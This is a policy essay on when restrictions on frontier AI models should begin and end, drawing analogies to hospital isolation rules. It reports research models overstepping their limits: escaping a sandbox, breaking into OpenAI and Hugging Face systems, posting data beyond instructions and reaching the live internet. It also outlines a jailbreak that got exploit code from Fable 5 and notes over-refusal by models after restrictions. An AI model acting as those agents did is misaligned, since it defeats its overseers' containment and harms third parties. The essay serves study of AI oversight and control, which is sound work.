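The most direct way to find out whether a model helps amateurs do dangerous biology is to watch amateurs work with it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks.

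This is better evidence than a written biology test, because someone who gets a correct protocol from a chatbot may still contaminate the sample. But a trial of this size can miss an important effect if few people complete all the tasks. Suppose it has two equal groups, and 5% of novices complete all the tasks without AI and 10% with it. That would be about four people in one group and eight in the other, a gap that often arises by chance. The trial would have at best about a 1 in 5 chance of finding a significant difference. If a developer had put the probability of such a doubling at 30% beforehand, a null result should lower it only to about 26%, whereas three negative smears in the example above lowered a 30% probability to 5%.

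A null result also applies only to the models tested. A newer model may explain why a step failed, read a photograph of a culture dish or plan an experiment where the older one could not. Similarly, a patient who had a negative smear last spring needs a new one if he has shared a room with an infectious person since. By contrast, if mid-2025 models had helped novices a great deal, a developer could reasonably assume that stronger models would too.

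Developers also release new models faster than researchers can complete trials. Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, when Anthropic was already assessing Opus 4.6. A provider could use such a trial to relax the safeguards on a 2025 model, but many of its customers would already have moved to a newer one. Some precautions on models will therefore probably end because the model becomes obsolete, without anyone finding out whether they were necessary.

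Faster and cheaper tests are still useful for deciding when to start a restriction. Developers can run them on every model and repeat the laboratory trial when scores rise sharply. To lift a restriction on a new model, they would need either a trial large enough to detect the smallest effect that matters or tests of the safeguards, which take days or weeks instead of months.

### The phased release of GPT-5.6 Sol

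In June 2026 OpenAI restricted GPT‑5.6 Sol, a model it had judged to be below "Critical" for cybersecurity. Critical is the most serious threshold in OpenAI's safety framework, one level above "High". OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports tests on Chromium, the open-source basis of Chrome, and on Firefox. Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but it didn't produce a complete working attack on its own.

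It nevertheless began on 26 June with a limited preview. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reported about 20 approved customers. OpenAI said it started this way because the US government had asked it to and because benchmarks could not capture every way that people might use the model or combine it with other tools.

The government's request probably mattered more to the delay than OpenAI's own doubts. OpenAI wrote that this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users and defenders. A company that had chosen the delay only because of its own doubts would have had less reason to complain. The uncertainty was still real, because a test that fails to produce an attack under one set of conditions doesn't rule out an attack under others. CDC likewise asks doctors to consider other evidence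 about the patient alongside a single negative smear.

OpenAI used the preview to continue testing, partly to see whether legitimate users could finish normal work without too many blocks and delays. It had already used more than 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which work across many prompts and situations. But it didn't publish which test result would end the preview. It expected wider release "in the coming weeks" and published the system card for that launch on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

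Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote a bill to regulate AI, objected that appointees were deciding company by company who got access, without a law or oversight. Her criticism applies even if the delay was sensible, because a customer left off the list could not have known what it needed to show to get on it.

### How the government came to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Sol preview followed a far more disruptive restriction. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of Project Glasswing partners. The two products share an underlying model, so only the safeguards kept Fable's users from Mythos's cyber capabilities. Before the release, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and others had helped test those safeguards for thousands of hours in total.

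On 11 June, Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had got round them. According to Anthropic, the researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials. After hours of talks the next day, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models, according to a company source, but Anthropic didn't withdraw them.

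That evening, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he threatened civil and criminal penalties and gave no basis for the restriction, which applied "until further notice". The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic couldn't check nationality, so everyone lost access. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

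The government explained itself mainly through advisers and unnamed officials. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had found a jailbreak and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks argued that a bypass leading to a cyberweapon was serious almost by definition. He also said the administration had acted reluctantly and wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic patched the flaw.

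Another possible reason was concern about Chinese access. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported worries that Chinese users could copy the model's abilities. But Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) noted that it was unclear what evidence the government had for suspecting that a China-linked group had used the jailbreak. Anthropic said officials had not raised Chinese access with it.

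Anthropic disputed how serious the jailbreak was. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the jailbreak as essentially asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. The company said the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. It later found that every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack.

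Sacks's case was stronger than those findings alone suggest. A doctor worries about a cough because of what may be causing it, and a small breach in Fable's safeguards could have been the first sign of a larger one. If somebody had extended it, the public would have had a route to Mythos-level attacks. But the government had helped test the safeguards for weeks, so it had more evidence than one phone call. By Anthropic's account, government researchers who later tested both the old and the new safeguards agreed that they were extremely strong. The evidence since June suggests that the breach was minor, although officials could not have been sure of that on the first night.

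### The security leaders' objections

Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to reverse the order. The signatories argued that the order took the best tools from defenders while attackers could still use other models for the same work. The letter had more than 40 signatures on 14 June (Axios, *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026), and nearly 150 security leaders eventually signed it (Axios, *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*).

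Much of the dispute was over "proofs of concept", short pieces of code that demonstrate a flaw. Attackers can build on them, but defenders need them to understand a flaw and check that a repair works. Stamos said Fable 5 could write them but, unlike the Mythos models, could not turn them into fully autonomous attacks. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who reviewed Amazon's report for Anthropic, thought the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask. She warned that any fix would make the model less useful for defence.

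Others who worked in security criticized the letter. SC Media quotes Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security company, as saying that the letter's statements contradicted each other. He noted that most defenders could not use Mythos anyway, because Anthropic limited it to Glasswing members. Davi Ottenheimer, a security veteran who opposed the government's order, accused some signatories of playing down abilities they had earlier called a threat. These criticisms weaken the claim that defenders had lost Mythos, but not the complaint about Fable 5, which anyone could use until 12 June.

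Some lawyers doubted that Commerce had the authority for its action. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Lutnick applied a rule about military intelligence in certain countries to foreign nationals from every country. Export law restricts the release of technology, and a user who gets answers from a model never sees its weights or code. Commerce could reply that people can use the answers to train a copy, but under earlier rules, potential access to a technology alone does not count as a release.

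### How the models came back

Mythos 5, the less restricted product, returned first, while Fable 5 stayed offline. In a letter of 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to listed organisations and their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, put the list at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change it "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Restoring Mythos 5 first makes sense if officials trusted a short list of known users more than the safeguards on a product open to the public.

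On 30 June, Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 became available worldwide the next day. Anthropic had added the classifier against Amazon's technique. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), citing Lutnick's letter, lists three commitments Anthropic had also made: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to restore the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

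*Fable's Return and Fallout* reports complaints from legitimate users that, after its return, Fable 5 refused basic biology questions and handled some coding tasks less well than before.

### Which restrictions had an exit

Only the hospital measures in the table had a stopping rule specific enough for an outsider to check.

| Restriction | Reason for starting | Exit stated at the start | What happened |
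|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation for suspected tuberculosis | Symptoms and an X-ray | Tuberculosis unlikely, plus another diagnosis or three negative smears | Depends on the patient |
| ASL-3 safeguards on Opus 4 | Anthropic couldn't rule out the danger | Possible removal if Anthropic concluded that the model was below the threshold | Trials published since then can't settle the question for newer models |
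| Limited preview of GPT-5.6 Sol | Government request and uncertainty about misuse | Wider release "in the coming weeks" | System card for the wider launch after 13 days |
| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | A reported jailbreak | None in the order | Mythos 5 partly restored after 14 days; controls lifted after 18 |

The June order did have an informal condition for ending it. Besides Sacks's public statement, US officials told Anthropic that they would lift the restrictions once it had addressed their concerns (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). But nobody outside the talks knew what would satisfy the officials. On 18 June, four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick which criteria he would use to restore access, when he would decide and who had the final say. Their questions, in *Recent Application of Export Administration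 Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), also covered the evidence for the order and whether Commerce had tested other models by the same standard.

Informal conditions for lifting a restriction can also expand. Sacks had asked for a patch, while the final agreement also covered cooperation on future models. That cooperation may be worthwhile, but it addresses a different risk from the jailbreak that justified the order, and a hospital can't keep a recovered patient isolated until he agrees to future check-ups.

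The threshold for starting a restriction can also determine when to end it. Suppose that a serious jailbreak would cause $50 million of damage a day, and that withdrawing the model would prevent all of it but cost users $2 million a day. Withdrawal is worthwhile if the chance that the jailbreak is serious is above 4%. At 10%, it prevents $5 million of expected damage a day. If tests then lower the chance to 3%, it prevents only $1.5 million a day, which is less than it costs users, and the provider should restore the model.

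A repair can also justify lifting the restriction. If a patch stops 99% of the harm, a serious jailbreak would cause only $500,000 of damage a day, so the withdrawal wouldn't be worth its cost even if the jailbreak were certainly serious. Hospitals likewise end isolation after either a new diagnosis or effective treatment. The 99% figure may not hold, because Anthropic's classifier reached that rate against the technique in Amazon's report, and an attacker may find a variation that gets through more often.

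Anthropic has proposed a common scale for scoring jailbreaks, which could make such decisions more predictable. The scale would measure how much capability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. On the published evidence, Amazon's technique would score low for added capability but higher for ease of use and discovery, because it took little more than a request to review code.

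The scale would do part of what CDC's table does by linking a type of warning sign to a response. But for the worst jailbreaks, Anthropic would start preliminary measures after confirming their severity, whereas empiric precautions start before confirmation. A provider could follow hospital practice more closely by blocking the reported technique at once, even if that meant more false alarms for a few days. It could then use the score to decide whether to tighten or remove the block.

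### Should restrictions expire on a fixed date?

Restrictions tend to outlast their reasons, and a fixed expiry would counter that. An official who restores a model may be blamed for a later attack, while keeping it offline hurts many users who can't easily prove what they lost. With a deadline, the official has to make a case for continuing the restriction. Customers could also plan more easily. Spencer Fane points out that an 18-day suspension falls between the brief outages and the long-term failures that contracts usually cover.

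A predictable limit might also make companies more open. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a policy research group, warned in June that the order could discourage AI developers from being transparent with the government. A company that expects a short pause has less reason to hide a possible flaw than one that expects to lose its main product indefinitely.

But the danger can remain after the deadline passes. Someone who knows a working jailbreak can wait for the model to return. A developer that controls much of the evidence could also delay testing until the restriction expires. Hospitals avoid this problem by counting the 24 hours from the start of antibiotics, and they don't end isolation for drug-resistant tuberculosis based on time alone. Routine renewals could also make the deadline meaningless.

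US policy already includes one time limit. An executive order that President Trump signed in early June set up a voluntary framework for the government to examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. This limit suits the review of a new model because nobody depends on it yet. It gives less guidance on withdrawing a model that people already use, where even a few days can interrupt a company's work, or on what to do if reviewers find a serious problem on the last day.

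The better compromise is to set a deadline for the government to justify the restriction. An emergency order based on an unconfirmed report could lapse after, say, seven days unless the government gave the developer its evidence and named the test or repair that would end the restriction. The government could then extend the order, with further review dates, until the developer met that condition. If tests had confirmed a severe danger, the restriction should not expire automatically, because the public would regain access to a model that was still dangerous.

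Under such a rule, Lutnick would have had to state his conditions by 19 June. Anthropic's technical staff had met Commerce officials on 15 June, so both sides would have had time to examine the report. Anthropic might still have needed until the end of the month to train its classifier, but its customers would have known which conditions had to be met.

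## Should a restriction follow the route by which harm would spread?

In June the US government cut off access to two whole models because of one reported way to bypass Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Hospitals restrict more narrowly, choosing extra precautions based on how an infection spreads. A deadlier disease doesn't automatically require stricter isolation. An AI provider could likewise ask how a capability would do harm before deciding what to restrict.

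### Why measles needs a special room and HIV does not

CDC was able to drop the separate isolation category for bloodborne infections while HIV was still usually fatal because of how these infections spread. CDC's *Guideline for Isolation Precautions* (2007) explains that HIV and the hepatitis B and C viruses spread only rarely in health care, through broken or pierced skin or a mucous membrane. Standard precautions already protect against that. Measles kills a much smaller share of the people it infects, but air currents can carry the virus to someone who has never been in the patient's room. Measles patients therefore need a room with special ventilation, which would not prevent HIV from spreading through a needlestick.

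CDC in effect guards against less likely routes of spread when the disease is worse. It recommends isolation rooms for smallpox, although the disease spreads mostly by droplets and contact and may travel far through the air only in unusual circumstances. It also suggests that staff may be wise to put on a mask 6 to 10 feet from a patient, instead of the traditional 3 feet, especially if the pathogen is new or highly virulent.

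### Advice, actions and weights

An AI model can contribute to harm by three main routes. A user can act on its advice. An agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks with software tools, can do the damage itself, whether or not its user wanted that. Or someone can obtain the weights and run the model without the provider's safeguards. The pairings in the table are inferences from how each safeguard works.

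| Route | A restriction that blocks it | A restriction that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Advice in text | A classifier that checks the answer before the user sees it | Cutting the model off from the internet, because the user can still act on the answer |
| Actions through tools | Removing the tool, or sealing off the computer the agent works on | Checking the user's identity, if the agent goes further than an honest user asked |
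| Possession of the weights | Security that stops anyone copying them | A classifier on the provider's servers, because the new holder doesn't use those servers |

The loss model can include routes. In its formulas, t was the share of harm that a restriction removes. Let w be the share of harm that takes a particular route, and e the share of that harm the restriction stops. Then, with one term for each route,

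t = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + w₃e₃

Suppose 90% of a model's expected harm comes from advice and 10% from agents. An internet ban that stops 95% of the agents' harm and none of the advice removes 9.5% of the total. A text classifier that stops 80% of the harmful advice and none of the agents' actions removes 72%. If the two shares are reversed, the ban removes 85.5% and the classifier 8%. The total harm, H, is the same in both cases, so the provider can't choose between the measures by knowing only how severe the danger is.

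The Frontier Model Forum sorts safeguards against biological misuse into five kinds by what they do, and most of them suit some routes better than others:

- Capability limitation, such as data filtering, changes the model itself, so it keeps some effect after a theft. An agent with web search may be able to look up what its training left out.
- Behavioural alignment, mainly refusal training, can cover both advice and actions, but it may be less robust wherever people can fine-tune the model.
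- Detection and intervention works only on traffic that the provider can see. A monitor that reads the chat but not the tool commands will miss much of what an agent does.
- Access control covers who may use a model and also which outside systems the model can reach, so most limits on tools belong here.
- Supporting ecosystem mitigations act outside the model. If a company that makes DNA to order screens for dangerous sequences, it can catch an order whichever route led to it.

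The Forum's brief covers models that people have accessed legitimately, so it doesn't address theft. In 2024, OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* described the difficulty of stopping anyone from copying the weights out while giving researchers enough access to do their work. Unlike a classifier's false alarms, which burden customers, restricting access to the weights burdens staff.

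### Restrictions on tools

Internet access lets an agent both read and send, and a provider can allow one without the other. In *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, Condon (2026) reports that OpenAI agents found freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and then posted it elsewhere online, which went beyond their instructions. The information was public, so a filter for confidential material would not have stopped them. With a stored copy of the web instead of internet access, they could have searched for the information but not posted it. A stored copy goes out of date, though, which matters more to a customer who wants today's prices than to a model in training.

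A model that can run code can act on the computer it runs on and on anything that computer can reach. In July 2026 an OpenAI research model got round its isolation during a cybersecurity test, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). It broke into parts of the company's research infrastructure and into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then paused its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a limited and more secure way to run code, then reviewed each type of work separately.

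That pause followed the route, since it depended on what a run could do. OpenAI now also requires stronger sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) for any work that runs code a model has written. The rule also covers software that could be compromised while processing a model's output, because even plain text can do damage if a vulnerable program reads it.

Connected accounts are harder to seal off because the user wants the agent to work inside them. Before a release, OpenAI's staff try a new model in their daily work, where it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal systems. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI considers this a large change in risk and relies less on isolation at this stage. The company watches especially for models that take data out of the company or send confidential information to the wrong place. By default, staff who use the coding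 tool Codex must also run an automatic reviewer, which hands risky-looking operations back to them. A provider could give customers similar protection by letting an agent read email and draft replies but requiring the user to press send.

Laboratory equipment turns a model's output into physical material. The Frontier Model Forum lists proposals to license or audit "cloud labs", automated facilities that run biological experiments for customers, and to limit how a chatbot uses specialised biological design tools. It also notes that legitimate uses are so varied that a rule about permitted ones is hard to write, and that a determined group could look for an unregulated laboratory or try to build its own. When the Forum published its brief in July 2025, the law did not require companies to screen DNA orders, and some did not.

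Tools can also be more dangerous together than apart. To leak a company's files, an agent must be able both to read them and to send them outside, for example by posting online. A provider that approves tools one at a time would overlook this, so it should review the whole set that an agent will have.

### One ladder or separate controls

If the hospital comparison is right, a single scale of risk levels should work less well than separate controls for each subject and route. One model might give expert advice on viruses but be poor with software, while another might be good at hacking but weak in biology. A single scale would place both at a high level and give each the other's restrictions as well as its own. CDC's seven isolation categories of 1970 over-isolated patients in much the same way.

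OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* already separates risks by subject, listing cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as distinct areas. But the company also uses a short scale of capability levels. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the High level needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

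The July break-in tested this arrangement. OpenAI had no plans to release the model mainly responsible, which was about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it treated as High. Safeguards that a developer must have in place by release give little protection against a model that does damage during a test. On this reading, the ladder failed because most of its requirements covered only one route, use by customers.

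Another possibility is that OpenAI's capability levels were sound but the company assigned the model to the wrong one. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reports the view that the company may already have passed its own Critical level. One sign of that level is a model that can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. If the experts were right, better testing would have triggered that response without any new scheme. The incident therefore supports controls by route but doesn't settle whether they are needed.

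A single ladder also has practical advantages. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* describes how a company can set risk thresholds in advance, commit to particular measures at each one, and be ready to pause if those measures are not in place. Outsiders can then compare one test result with one promise, as the experts in Fortune did within weeks of the break-in. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, lists outside oversight and conditions for halting development among the features that companies' policies share. Both are easier to write for a few levels than for many combinations of subject and route. Four subjects and three routes would make 12 combinations, each with its own test and standard, and after an accident a company could argue that the case belonged to a different combination.

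A ladder also accounts for how one route can open another. An agent that can run code may gain access to the internet, and an agent on the internet could help someone steal the weights. Very capable models are more dangerous on several routes at once, and a general level captures that better than 12 separate judgements.

Since the summer, OpenAI has combined the two approaches, using capability to decide which models to monitor and the route by which harm would spread to decide which activities to watch. It now monitors all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, for every model at least as capable as Sol. For Astra, which it thought might be Critical, it extended the monitoring to all use with tools. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

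In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* added a division of precautions by stage. The company mainly contains models during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely during staff use, and guards against both misuse and misalignment after release. The stage roughly indicates how harm would spread, because it determines which tools a model has and who can access it. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI is strictest during research because the models haven't finished their safety training, they take huge numbers of actions that nobody checks individually, and some projects are much larger than ordinary use, such as one that put 10,000 agents to work on a single mathematical problem.

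A ladder of capability levels is probably best used to decide when a company must act, and the route by which harm would spread to decide what it does. Rules about routes can be simple. For example, whether a training run has live internet access is a yes-or-no question, and an auditor can check it more easily than whether a model has reached the Critical level.

### When the route is misjudged

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, WHO held that the virus spread mainly by droplets and contact. In March 2020 it told the public that COVID-19 was not airborne. It advised surgical masks for routine care and reserved respirators for procedures that produce fine particles, such as inserting a breathing tube. CDC had first recommended respirators for all care of these patients, but in March it accepted surgical masks where respirators were scarce.

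Supporters of the droplet view pointed out that most infections happened at close range and that the virus spread far less readily than measles. Critics replied that fine particles are also most concentrated near the person exhaling them, so close-range infection fits either route. Critics also pointed to outbreaks that droplets alone could hardly explain. After a choir rehearsal in Washington State in March 2020, 53 of the 61 people who attended had confirmed or probable COVID-19, including the singer who probably brought it.

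In July 2020, 239 scientists backed an appeal to health authorities to take airborne spread of COVID-19 seriously. Within days, WHO accepted that it could not rule this out in crowded, badly ventilated rooms. By the spring of 2021, both WHO and CDC had revised their guidance to recognise that people could catch the virus by inhaling it. The delay mattered because droplets and fine airborne particles call for different measures. A plastic screen on a shop counter stops droplets, but fine particles drift round it. Opening a window does more to reduce them than wiping the counter.

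The sharp line between droplets and airborne particles had been doubtful for years. CDC's 2007 guideline explains that the traditional boundary of 5 micrometres in diameter came from research on tuberculosis and can't be generalized to other organisms. Particles of 30 micrometres or more can stay suspended in air. CDC described airborne spread of the related SARS virus of 2003 within a room as "suggested, though not proven". The guideline still kept droplet and airborne precautions separate, so staff had to choose between them.

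In April 2024 WHO published new terms agreed with several public health agencies, including CDC. WHO now uses the term "infectious respiratory particles" for particles of any size that spread disease "through the air". Someone may inhale them, near the source or far from it, or they may land directly on the mouth, nose or eyes. The new terms describe the routes better, but a hospital still has to decide when a patient's particles justify a respirator or a special room.

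OpenAI made a different mistake in September 2026. It had identified the right route but wrongly believed it had closed that route. On 20 September an agent that was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web gained limited access to the real internet and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's admission that its safety case, the argument for why the work was safe, "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". The safety case also assumed that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded, and it did so within 15 minutes. A person began investigating three minutes later.

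Stopping the run took about another two and a half hours. Under rules OpenAI described in August, teams should pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind is false. Empiric precautions follow the same logic. If the September alert was of that kind, the teams were about two hours late. OpenAI has since built a central control that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, though people still have to give the order.

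OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Unlike the export order in June, this pause had stated conditions for ending it. OpenAI would confirm that it had closed the gap and carry out more adversarial tests. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that training resumed on 1 October. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*, reports that OpenAI used some of its strongest models to attack its own barriers in the new tests and found further weaknesses.

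OpenAI now bars live internet access from frontier training until it has developed stronger security. Kitson notes that complete isolation isn't yet feasible, because some monitoring and testing still needs outside connections, and that Anthropic has taken a similar step for its internal evaluations. The ban matches the route by which harm would spread well, but it covers only training. When OpenAI's staff start to use the same model in their work, it regains internet access and can also access their messages and code. The company then depends on the model's alignment and on noticing problems quickly.

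## Does one provider's restriction help when others have none?

OpenAI's internet ban applies only to its own training runs, and a provider's classifiers screen only the requests sent to that provider. If one company refuses a user, that user can try another. Hospitals face a similar problem because a carrier who leaves one hospital can bring the organism to the next.

### Hospitals that share patients

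Slayton, Toth and colleagues (2015), in *Vital Signs*, a CDC report, used computer simulations to estimate how much hospitals gain by acting together. Their test case was CRE, a group of gut bacteria that resist carbapenems, antibiotics that doctors often reserve for infections other antibiotics can't treat. One simulation covered 5 years in a network of 10 facilities (four hospitals and six nursing homes). The other covered 15 years in a network of 102 facilities, modelled on the 28 hospitals and 74 nursing homes of Orange County, California.

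The researchers compared three policies. At baseline, facilities used contact precautions only for carriers whom routine tests happened to find. Under independent action, up to 15% of hospitals also began screening for carriers and isolating them once those hospitals had seen a set number of cases. Under coordinated action, every facility shared its CRE results with a public health authority, which decided where to step up prevention.

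| Simulated patients who acquired CRE | 10 facilities, 5 years | 102 facilities, 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2,141 | 35,159 |
| Independent action | 1,590 | 31,885 |
| Coordinated action | 406 | 12,614 |

Coordination led to 74% fewer acquisitions than independent action in the small network. The paper reports a 55% reduction for the large network, although its counts give about 60%. Independent action still reduced acquisitions from the baseline, by 26% in the small network and 9% in the large one.

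The comparison somewhat favors coordination, because every facility took part in the coordinated approach, while at most 15% of hospitals acted in the independent one. Slayton and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage would shrink if more hospitals acted alone. But coordination also protected more patients per test. In the small network, it protected 35 patients per 1,000 screening tests, compared with 11 under independent action.

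There is less evidence from real hospitals. South Dakota made CRE reporting mandatory in 2013 and worked with its two main hospital systems and neighbouring states. Infections fell from 24 in 2012 to 4 in 2014, though with so few cases and no comparison state, some of that fall could be chance. The Hospitalist quotes Thomas Frieden, then CDC's director, making the stronger claim that facilities that "go it alone" can't effectively protect their own patients.

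AI providers probably gain less from acting alone than hospitals do. Patients don't choose a hospital for its poor infection control, so each hospital that improves reduces the spread. But people who want to misuse AI can look for the provider with the weakest safeguards.

### Switching to a more permissive model

Marshall and colleagues measured how much a user could gain by switching between models on BioTIER, their test of biology refusals. DeepSeek-V3.1, the least restrictive of the 52 models, answered 379 of the 398 prompts that models should refuse for ordinary users (95.2%). Adding a second permissive model raised the total to 384, and six models together reached 388. Adding more models did not raise it further. Someone seeking to misuse these models therefore gains little from combining them and needs only to find one that is permissive enough.

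Results differed among four leading closed models that the team retested in July. GPT-5.5, Grok 4.20, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 together answered about 60% of the prompts, and Opus answered none that the other three all refused. All four refused the remaining 40% or so. If these were the only models in the world, Opus's strictness would matter for those prompts, because a single permissive model could have answered them, but DeepSeek-V3.1 already answers nearly all of them.

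BioTIER doesn't grade accuracy, however, so the answers it counts may not be useful. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes transcripts from the 2025 laboratory trial in which AI gave novices no significant advantage. The models often gave bad advice, such as recommending the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong way to join them. The 95.2% is therefore an upper bound on how much of the restricted content a user could get from DeepSeek-V3.1, and is weak evidence of how much harm would follow. The true figure may move closer to that bound as models improve, since a 2026 model recommended the correct fragments and method.

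### When a lone restriction is worth its cost

The switching result suggests that a restriction by only one provider mostly burdens legitimate users. Misusers switch to a more permissive model, while a virologist whose employer pays for only one service goes without an answer. Hugging Face had a similar experience when it investigated the July break-in by OpenAI's research model. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), commercial models refused to analyse material from the live attack, so the company ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own computers. The refusals hindered the victim but would not have hindered an attacker using GLM-5.2. Hugging Face could switch because it had the staff and equipment to run a large model, which a small clinic probably wouldn't have.

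The other conclusion is that a lone restriction still matters while the restricted model is much more capable than the alternatives. The loss model can include both. Let r be the share of the prevented harm that misusers still manage to do with another model. It rises with the number who switch and with the quality of what they switch to. Restricting a flagged case is then worthwhile when

q > K / (t(1 − r)H)

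In the earlier example, each block cost users $10 and prevented $9,000 of damage if the request was dangerous. About 1 flagged request in 112 was dangerous, so blocking cost users about $1,120 per dangerous case. If misusers can still do half the harm elsewhere, blocking prevents $4,500 of damage per dangerous case and is easily worthwhile. If they can do 90% of it elsewhere, blocking prevents only $900, which is less than it costs, so the provider should drop it. The benefit equals the cost when r, the share of the harm misusers can still do elsewhere, is about 88%.

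### How far open-weight models trail

Open-weight models are the alternatives that matter most, because nobody can withdraw them. In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), put their lag behind frontier models in cyber capabilities at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reached a similar conclusion about GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from the research group Epoch AI, gives an estimate for the autumn.

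| Skill tested | Open-weight model | Comparable closed models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow cyber tasks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Attacks on simulated networks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Overall ability (CAISI) | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Cyber index, October (Barry) | GLM-5.3 | The best of 6 to 7 months earlier | 6 to 7 months |

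The last row doesn't show that the gap has widened since July. AISI compared release dates, while Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), counts back from October, some weeks after GLM-5.3 came out.

Models a few months apart can still differ greatly in ability. In July, AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a simulated corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to attack. Their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best US models. On a set of 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, the best models gained full control in 20 cases on average and Kimi K3 in none.

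Such leads don't last long. Anthropic restricted its Mythos preview in April because the model could build complete attacks without human help. By late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) had written in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models with comparable abilities "have now arrived". They found that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. They wrote for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but Barry also estimates that GLM-5.3 is roughly level with the best closed models of the spring.

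Anthropic's restriction on Mythos therefore gave trusted defenders a head start of about five months. Fasano and colleagues report that they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. That is a substantial benefit from one company's decision, but finding a flaw protects nobody until the repair reaches users. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) showed in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that GLM-5.3 could use repairs Mozilla had published for Firefox to attack users who had not yet received them, for about $1,000 of computing.

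*Who Does Withholding Delay?* points out that the lag between releases is not the same as the delay to an attacker. A criminal may need weeks to adopt a new model, or may have no use for it until a suitable target appears. The real delay could be longer than the lag in the table, or it could make no difference to a particular attack.

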